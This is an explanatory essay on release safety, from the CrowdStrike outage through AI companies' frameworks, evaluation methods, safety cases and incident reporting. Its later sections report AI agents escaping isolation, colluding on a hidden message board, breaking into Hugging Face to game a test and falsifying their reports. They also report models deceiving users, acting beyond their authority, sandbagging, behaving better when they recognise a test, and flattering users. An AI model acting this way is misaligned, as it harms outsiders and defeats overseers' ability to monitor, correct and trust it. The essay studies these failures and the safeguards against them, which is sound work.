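CrowdStrike, an American security company, had many of these safeguards when it caused one of the largest computer failures in history. Its Falcon software runs on customers' machines and monitors them for attacks. On 19 July 2024 an update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

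CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. Its first review (CrowdStrike, 2024) explained that new versions of the program went through automated and manual tests, then a staged release that began on the company's own computers. CrowdStrike sent descriptions of new kinds of attack separately, in small files that Falcon reads while running. It classed these files as configuration data, not code, and sent them out quickly so that customers would not be exposed to a new attack while they waited. These files did not go through a staged release.

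CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced that February. A new version of Falcon could look for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this feature allowed each update file to set patterns for 21 pieces of information about an event, but Falcon's code supplied only 20.

The mismatch did no harm at first because the 21st field held a wildcard, which accepts anything, in all 12 automated test cases and in the first several update files sent to customers. Falcon therefore never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent a file with a specific pattern in that field. A separate checking program approved the file because it relied on the same wrong definition. The next time Windows reported activity on a pipe, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20,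 accessed invalid memory, and crashed. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a crash stops the whole machine.

This fault, like the signalling fault at Wenzhou, stayed hidden until a particular condition occurred, which took five months. A single test with a real pattern in the 21st field would have exposed it.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but didn't restore those that had crashed. Falcon starts very early when Windows loads, to catch malicious programs that also start early, and many machines crashed again before they could download the corrected file. People had to repair these machines one by one. Aspire TS's *CrowdStrike BSOD Workground Guide* (2024), a copy of the repair instructions, tells users to start each one in safe mode, a reduced form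 of Windows, and warns that they may need a recovery key for an encrypted disk.

By the evening of 29 July, the number of Falcon's Windows installations online was back to about 99 per cent of its level in the week before the update. The company had corrected its own systems in little more than an hour, but the repair took ten days because the fault had disabled the affected machines, and a machine must be working to receive a rollback.

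The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. Delta Air Lines estimated its own loss at about $500 million. Both figures are rough and come from parties with a financial interest, and the first leaves out small firms and the rest of the world. CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the cost, and an error budget for CrowdStrike's own service would not have measured their losses.

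A staged release would probably have prevented nearly all of the crashes. Computers crashed as soon as Windows next reported activity on a pipe, so even a short first stage would have revealed the fault. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in a thousand of the affected computers, about 8,500 would have crashed. Its monitoring would have had to count a computer that stopped reporting as a failure, because a crashed computer sends no error report. Security updates need to go out quickly, but a delay of some minutes would have reduced customers' protection only slightly.

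CrowdStrike listed six gaps and began closing them at once.

| Gap | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of fields defined with the number supplied | An automatic check when engineers build the program | In use from 27 July 2024 |
| Falcon could read past the end of its list | A check before each read, and a real 21st value | Due for release by 9 August |
| Tests used only wildcards in the 21st field | A test with a real pattern for every field | Done by 6 August |
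| The checking program relied on the wrong definition | A comparison with the values Falcon really supplies | Due by 19 August |
| Later update files did not get the full tests | Tests for every new file | Done by 6 August |
| Update files had no staged release | Release in stages, with customers able to choose when to accept a file | Done by 6 August |

The first five changes address this fault and others like it. The sixth, staged release, would also limit the damage from faults nobody has imagined, so it is the most valuable.

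CrowdStrike's analysis is unusually good on the technical side. It blames no one and shows how the mistake got past each check, in enough detail for other engineers to look for the same weakness in their own products. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the code. The most important gap was the lack of staged releases, but the analysis states only that each update file should go out in stages. It doesn't explain who had decided otherwise or whether anyone had objected. A postmortem can cover why a decision seemed reasonable without blaming anyone, and here that would have helped other companies more than the explanation of the missing 21st value.

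### Do teams that release often break more?

Judging whether frequent releases are dangerous in general requires evidence from more than one company. DORA, a research group that has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018, has surveyed software teams about this for more than a decade. Its researchers measure throughput, roughly how quickly changes reach users, and instability, how often releases need urgent repair or cause unplanned work. Their early surveys suggested that releasing several times a day could make teams more reliable, because each release was smaller.

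DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, sorted teams into seven groups. Two of them, with about 40 per cent of respondents, combined fast delivery with low instability, and DORA concluded that the trade-off between speed and stability is a "myth". The survey shows that a team can have both, but not that releasing more often makes a team stable. Another 15 per cent of respondents worked in slower teams with very stable systems, and 11 per cent in teams that delivered regularly but had frequent failures. Some teams may also release often because they are already stable, with good tests and quick rollback.

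The same survey suggests that the routine described above is far from universal. A company can release as fast as Google and still recover more slowly. About 38 per cent of respondents said that more than 16 per cent of their changes cause a failure that needs repair. Only 21 per cent said they usually restore service within an hour, and more than 40 per cent said it takes a day or longer.

### AI use and instability

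In 2024 DORA estimated that each 25 per cent increase in the use of AI was associated with 7.2 per cent more instability and 1.5 per cent less throughput. By 2025, when 90 per cent of respondents used AI at work, AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) singled out the instability as the disappointing part of the results.

DORA expressed the 2025 effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary, and showed them on a chart whose scale ends at 0.2. An effect of 0.2 is small. If two groups differed by that much, a randomly chosen person from the group with more instability would report more of it than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups were the same. Because the two years use different units, readers can't tell from the published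 figures whether the link grew or shrank. RedMonk also noted that DORA's groups of teams change from year to year, which makes trends hard to follow.

DORA found no sign that instability did less harm where people used more AI. It was testing an argument, made by some engineers, that instability matters less if AI also helps teams repair faults faster. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised that speed improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

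These results have two main weaknesses. First, the data are correlations, so teams under heavy pressure may both use more AI and break more things. DORA compares people with similar traits and working conditions, but it can adjust only for factors its survey covers. Second, the answers are estimates by the people doing the work, who can misjudge badly. DORA cites a METR study in which developers who were 19 per cent slower with AI believed it had made them 20 per cent more efficient. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in surveys by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year. AI tools improved over that period, so changing expectations probably explain much of the fall.

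DORA's measure of AI adoption also combines reliance on AI, frequency of use and trust in its output. AI enthusiasts may therefore score high on adoption, and they may also describe their own work generously. This makes the favourable findings less convincing but the link between adoption and instability somewhat more credible, because enthusiasts would tend to understate instability.

DORA's May 2026 report was about the financial return on AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) describes its main message as a warning that AI without good engineering multiplies existing problems, and mentions a dip in productivity during the first one to three months of use. More recent evidence on stability comes from records that software tools collect automatically, so it does not depend on people's memory. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* found, across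 22,000 developers, that incidents per code change had risen by 242.7 per cent and the number of unreviewed changes by 31 per cent.

Confident Commit (2026), in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, analysed over 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026 and instead found that success rates on the main version of teams' code had recovered from a five-year low. Both publishers sell tools to software teams, and they measured different things. Code can pass more of its tests and still cause more incidents for users, particularly if AI writes both the code and the tests.

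Some companies are adding safeguards as the volume of code grows. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, and that the company reviewed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, reports that CloudKitchens had so far seen no fall in code quality, and that it sends over 80 per cent of its service releases to a small share of traffic first. Both responses make sense even if AI-written code is no worse, because a team that doubles its changes at the same failure rate per change will have twice as many failures.

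### Harms that a release experiment can measure

Crashes, errors, slow pages and lost sales suit these methods very well. They happen often, appear within seconds or hours, and leave a record in the company's own systems. The company also wants to know about them because they cost it money.

A leak of customers' card numbers has none of these advantages. The faulty payment page may still complete every purchase, so all the measures look normal, and customers learn of the theft weeks later, if at all. Victims who don't use the product are even harder to count. If a chatbot helps someone write a convincing fraud, the company's records show a satisfied user but not the victim, who is another company's customer. Very rare harms are unlikely to show up during a short stage, as the earlier calculation for a billion conversations a day showed.

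A company can also measure the wrong thing accurately. It may count users' approval of something that is bad for them, as OpenAI did before it withdrew a flattering version of its GPT-4o model in 2025.

Large companies often have enough users to detect slow harms. Suppose a health problem affects one user in 10,000 each month with the old version of a chatbot and two in 10,000 with the new one. If 100,000 people used the new version for a month, about 20 would have the problem, compared with an expected ten on the old version. If the new version were no worse, a count that high would occur only about once in 300 times. But the company has no record of its users' health. To collect that data, it would have to keep the users of each version separate for a month and ask them, with their consent, about their health, which is slower and more intrusive than counting errors.

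Even a perfect record would not expose a harm that both versions cause equally, because the experiment measures only the difference between them. An AI system can also get worse without being changed. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, explains that a model reflects the world as it was in its training data, so its answers can become less accurate as the world changes. A fraud detector trained on last year's scams may miss this year's, and so may its predecessor. The comparison would then show no difference, and a rollback would restore a version with the same weakness. To catch this, a company also needs a fixed standard, such as a minimum share of known frauds that the detector has to find each month.

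## How AI companies decide that a model is ready for release

A web company can release a change to a few customers first and restore the old version if they run into a fault. AI companies also release in stages, but some of the harms they worry about are so serious that a single case would be unacceptable. They therefore need a fixed standard that a model must meet before the public uses it, and someone with the authority to apply it.

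### What the tests measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets such a standard for the most dangerous abilities. It covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds for each of three abilities, roughly as follows.

| Ability | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training real help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people |
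| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people |
| Improving AI | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI must not release a model that reaches a High threshold until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

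Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. A high score is fairly clear evidence of an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or that the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention not to underestimate models as one feature that AI companies' policies share.

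Other tests measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it reports its work honestly and stays within its permissions. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI retried tricks that had defeated earlier safeguards and used automated attackers to search for new tricks. It also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI concluded that Astra respected security boundaries better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

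Companies also invite outsiders such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute to test some models before release, and let their own staff use a model first. Internal use limits exposure but does not eliminate it. The long-running model that OpenAI tried out with its staff in 2026 once published a result on a public website, although it was instructed to share it only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly removed the post but acknowledged that other people had already used the method in their own work.

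### Who has the final say

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, so the people who study the evidence most closely can't stop a release on their own. A committee of the board oversees the decisions.

In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that the research leaders for each kind of risk all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the different risks. Specialists may well do this better, as long as someone still looks for dangers that involve several of a model's abilities at once.

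Anthropic's policy originally set a level of protection for each level of model capability, much as biology laboratories do for dangerous germs. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided together whether the company had met the required level of protection. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability level that required them.

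Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case before release, and a corporate governance body has to judge the case adequate. That version also added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. OpenAI, by contrast, had dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and left it to other company policies.

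### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, nine days after adopting the new framework, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and it completed the rollout the next day. The new version failed in a way the framework did not cover. It flattered people, praising poor ideas, encouraging anger and supporting impulsive decisions.

In its postmortem of 2 May, OpenAI traced much of this to the training. The company had added a reward based on whether users gave answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. People often like an answer that agrees with them, and the new reward weakened the one that had been limiting flattery.

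OpenAI's formal tests of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to prefer it. Some expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model and judge its manner, said its behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no release test for flattery, so it had only a few people's impressions to weigh against the good results from the tests and the user trial. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

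Users soon complained in public, and by Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. It began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Two of the four conditions held well. People noticed the failure within days, and OpenAI could undo the release because it still had the previous version. Exposure was hardly limited, since about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week and the update reached them over two days. But a slower release might not have helped much. The small trial had used real conversations, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and flattering answers do well on that measure. Testing more users with the same measure would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

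OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a model even when its measurements looked good. It also promised to build tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let volunteers try some versions early. These measures address the mistake directly, but they allow managers to listen to testers without requiring it. Impressions are also hard to defend against a planned release date, as the engineers who doubted Starliner found.

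### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI's next major problems arose before release, while models were still in training. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. On 7 August the company determined that a different unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while staff ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

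The pause gave engineers time to separate risky work from the internet and to extend monitoring to much more of the training. OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. The new monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

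OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and wrote that the wider changes had been expensive and had delayed research. The company has a commercial reason to emphasise the expense and delay, but a recurring cost of that size is better evidence of commitment than a statement of principle.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own framework, which required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company halted some training but continued the rest, specified new controls and announced that it would rewrite the framework. It released GPT-6 Astra less than a month after the finding of 7 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that the model met the Critical threshold and that selected organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT users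 to follow within days.

OpenAI can argue that specifying the safeguards satisfied the rule, since the framework never required a permanent halt. But OpenAI also decided what counted as a halt and which safeguards were enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, had already objected that the company could rely on a selection of its proposed checks for misalignment without specifying which, and that some of the checks were poor. As Astra showed, a vague standard leaves the most room for judgement when the pressure to release is greatest.

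OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had announced stronger isolation a month earlier but was still introducing some of the measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the arrangements since then. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

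### The release that OpenAI cancelled

During the second pause, OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond its task without checking with the user.

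In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Kanchwala (2026) reported that the evidence came from two evaluations in which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous model. One tested whether a model stays within its authority, and the other tested whether it accurately reports what it has done. The two faults are worse in combination. If an agent deletes files without permission and says so, the user can restore them from a backup, but if it reports that all went well, the user may not find out until the backup has expired.

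Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible way to catch a decline in safety, but it works less well as the only standard, because a model can be safer than a poor predecessor and still be unsafe. If a company accepts a slight decline with each release, the declines can also add up to a large one, which is how the normalisation of deviance works.

The decision meant giving up a finished model and an October launch, which OpenAI is unlikely to have done for appearances alone. It is also consistent with the promise after GPT-4o that dishonest behaviour could block a release. But in one respect it was easier than the decision in April 2025, when the metrics were good and a few testers were uneasy, because in September 2026 the metrics were bad. It is still unknown how OpenAI would now treat a tester's concern that no metric supports.

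### Voluntary restraint and required tests

Scientists who commented on the cancellation mostly welcomed it and called for further safeguards. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and called for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

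AI releases lack a required test like the one for car brakes. A carmaker that sells a car with brakes that fail the test breaks the law and has to recall it. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders might never have learned that it had failed the company's own tests. A required test would also bind rivals with lower standards, which OpenAI's restraint can't do.

Requiring tests also has problems. A test written into law may be out of date by the next model, and a company can train a model to pass a test whose content it knows. Barez also worried that companies might capture the regulation for their own benefit. These are reasons to let an independent body update the tests, as aviation regulators do with their requirements, but they don't favour leaving the release decision with the company. OpenAI doesn't defend leaving it with the company either, and has said that it wants to work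 with Congress on mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic came closest to binding itself when it promised in 2023 to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures to handle. METR's list of common elements includes conditions for halting development, and Anthropic's were among the best known. In February 2026, the company removed its promise to pause even if its competitors did not.

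Anthropic's main argument against stopping was competition. If a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence on research and policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone. The company also wrote that the science of testing had turned out less clear than it had hoped, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the protections it had planned for the most capable models, especially against theft by governments, might be impossible without a government's help.

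Anthropic replaced the promise with separate statements of what it would do alone and what it thought the whole industry should do. It committed to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review. It would still consider delaying if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told TIME that he welcomed the greater openness but feared that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another objection is that a unilateral promise is useful precisely when competitors don't share it, because it gives them some assurance that the company making it won't overtake them if they slow down. No developer has to stop first if each will stop only when the others do.

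Anthropic's argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and less careful, and weakest when a short delay would do the company little harm. The old promise was also less binding than it seemed, since the company could remove it before having to keep it. The other frameworks also give companies ways out of their commitments, such as OpenAI's clause about rivals that release high-risk systems. Google DeepMind has written that its measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

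OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to swap positions on pausing that summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had said that the safeguards in a 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. That may be true, but outsiders most need to check a company's claims that its own safeguards are good enough. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

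### Less time for testing

All these decisions rest on tests, and companies have been giving testers less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI sometimes gave staff and outside groups only days to evaluate a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One former tester said that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months.

OpenAI replied that better automation had made testing more efficient. In its framework, published the same month, the company called for tests that can keep up with more frequent releases and occasional deeper checks on whether those tests still work. This is reasonable for known tests, since computers can run a thousand of them in an hour and the next model may need only those. But automation does much less to speed up finding out what else to test, because people need time to try things, notice surprises and investigate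 them. A company that cuts testing from months to days probably loses most of that exploration, while its list of completed tests stays just as long.

### Models that recognise a test

More testing time does not help if the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and never misbehaves in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but will not correct it.

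OpenAI has written that current models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced their test results. The clearest numbers come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, against one type of covert action, then tested them in 26 evaluations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

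However, the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, with the rate rising from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent in o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent in o4-mini. The researchers thought this probably caused part of the improvement. By a rough calculation, even if a model would otherwise have acted covertly every additional time it mentioned a test, this would explain only about a sixth of o3's improvement, but more than half of o4-mini's. The true share could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

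Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an experiment from one of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal pattern linked to telling a test from an ordinary conversation. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more often, though still less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 did under normal conditions. An outside tester who can only send questions to a model can't run this experiment, because it requires access to the model's internals.

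### Test questions from real use

Another approach is to make the test look like ordinary work. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such method. Researchers take recent conversations from users who allow it, remove identifying details and delete the old model's answer. The new model answers instead, and automated graders count how often it misbehaves. Researchers can compare this forecast with the model's actual behaviour after release.

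OpenAI tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations with successive GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4, it recorded its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before the release, so nobody could adjust them afterwards. Across all the models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If 10 answers in 100,000 were bad, the forecast would be about 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. When the rate of a behaviour changed substantially between models, the method predicted the change better than OpenAI's usual difficult test questions did.

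The models also had trouble recognising these tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4 per cent of genuine conversations that it wrongly labelled as tests, although it identified conventional tests almost every time. The difficulty of recognising replayed conversations as tests is the method's most valuable result, but it covers only models released before mid-2026, and a more capable model may detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

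Agents are harder to test in this way because replaying their work on real files could cause damage. OpenAI had a second model imitate the files and tools, using 120,000 records of work by its own staff. When the second model had enough information about the original task, an automated judge did little better than chance at telling the replayed work from the original.

Replaying conversations still can't reliably catch rare failures. OpenAI put the limit at about one message in 200,000. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10 per cent chance of including it, yet the company in the earlier staged-release example would see it about 100 times a day. Companies still need attackers who deliberately search for rare failures, and forecasts like those Jones and colleagues made.

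Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a more capable model. In OpenAI's experiments, this caused less error than imperfections in the replay itself, but the successive GPT-5 models were fairly close in ability. The error would probably grow with a larger jump in ability, which is also when good forecasts would matter most.

The paper behind the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describes how replaying old conversations divides the problem of coverage into running enough conversations and auditing the answers. Spending more on computing solves the first part. The flattering version of GPT-4o failed on the second, because the answers to real conversations were judged by the wrong measure. Replay would have produced plenty of flattering answers, but OpenAI would still have needed a grader, or an attentive person, that counted flattery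 as a fault.

Outsiders can use a version of the method. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when it used 100,000 public conversations from the WildChat collection, compared with 1.75 when it used OpenAI's own recent data. An independent tester could therefore usefully check a company's forecast without seeing its users' private conversations, if the company gave the tester access to the model before release.

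### From test results to a safety case

Someone still has to judge from the test results whether a model is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that judgement so that others can examine it. For an AI agent, the main claim might be that it will not damage customers' files. One supporting argument could be that the agent rarely exceeds its permissions, with replayed tasks as evidence. Another could be that a separate monitor stops the agent when it does, with trial attacks as evidence. Readers can then ask whether the monitor would fail in the same situations where the agent exceeds its permissions.

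In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies and governments adopt safety cases from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In September 2026, on the day it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines that apply the idea to training. They cover technical safeguards, working procedures and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

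OpenAI attributed its doubts about matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power to the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. A nuclear engineer can argue from the known strength of steel and the measured failure rates of valves. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting from tests how a model will behave in a new situation, so the step from evidence to claim is weakest where a safety case most depends on it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, argues for rethinking the foundations of AI safety cases in light of how safety-critical industries use them.

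Even an established industry can produce a bad safety case. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. An AI company that has released many models without disaster could easily make the same assumption.

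In aviation and nuclear power, the maker also has to convince a regulator that can refuse permission, whereas an AI company mostly has to convince its own leaders. But a safety case can be useful even before the theory behind it improves or a regulator exists, if its writers state their assumptions. For example, if a case for release assumes that the model did not recognise it was being tested, and researchers later find that it did, the company knows which approval to reconsider and which models it may need to withdraw.

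## Incident reports from AI companies and the laws that require them

A company can correct a false assumption in a safety case only if it hears about the failure that disproves it. The person who sees the failure first often has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it may mean losing a licence or delaying a promised product. Civil aviation has worked on this problem for fifty years, and people who design incident reporting for AI usually start from aviation's solution.

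### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA then asked pilots and air traffic controllers to report near misses. But because the FAA can also suspend a pilot's licence, few people trusted it with reports of their own mistakes. In 1976 it handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove anything that identifies the person and share the rest with the whole industry. They have received about two million reports. Because people choose what to report,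 nobody can use the reports to calculate how often a mistake occurs, but a handful can be enough to reveal a confusing chart.

Confidentiality doesn't protect a pilot whose mistake shows up on radar, so the FAA also offers limited immunity. If it learns of a violation from another source, it waives the penalty for a pilot who reported the violation to NASA within ten days, although the violation stays on the pilot's record. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. These limits prevent reckless pilots from avoiding every penalty by filing a report after each flight.

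The NTSB investigates aircraft accidents. Congress separated it in 1975 from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The separation matters because the FAA would be a poor judge of whether its own approvals or rules contributed to a crash. The NTSB can't fine anyone, and US law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use the facts it collects. A manufacturer's engineers can therefore help find the cause with less fear that the finding will decide a case against their employer.

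### Eight weeks from warning to disclosure

AI companies had no comparable arrangement in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. From 11 July they intruded into Hugging Face's systems to try to improve their test results. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

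According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Staff repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had its own security alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events on 20 July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

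The announcement came only two days after the alert, so a stricter disclosure deadline would have gained almost nothing. But about eight weeks had passed since the first warning, and the intrusion was largely over before OpenAI noticed it. In May the team had seen a near miss, in which the agents escaped their restrictions but had not yet harmed an outsider. As with United's warning in 1974, the information did not spread beyond the people who already had it.

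OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is introducing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Those rules address the failure in May more directly than any duty to tell the public would.

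### An outside investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI invited METR to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. This was too much for three people to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they described these agents as often unreliable.

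They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned task and took part anyway. In about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated, agents had also falsified small parts of their accounts of what they had done.

METR and OpenAI differed somewhat on the agents' motive. In its account, published the same day, OpenAI named looking up solutions online as a primary driver. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They could already produce the required answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI described this reasoning too, but the two accounts suggest different remedies. Hiding the answers better does little about agents that already have them, whereas removing impossible tasks or rewarding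 agents for stopping would take away much of the motive. OpenAI's figures support METR's emphasis, because 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so METR did not examine the warnings in May or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The investigation also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned fixes. An accident investigator would want to know why the May warning had no effect, but the public has only OpenAI's explanation.

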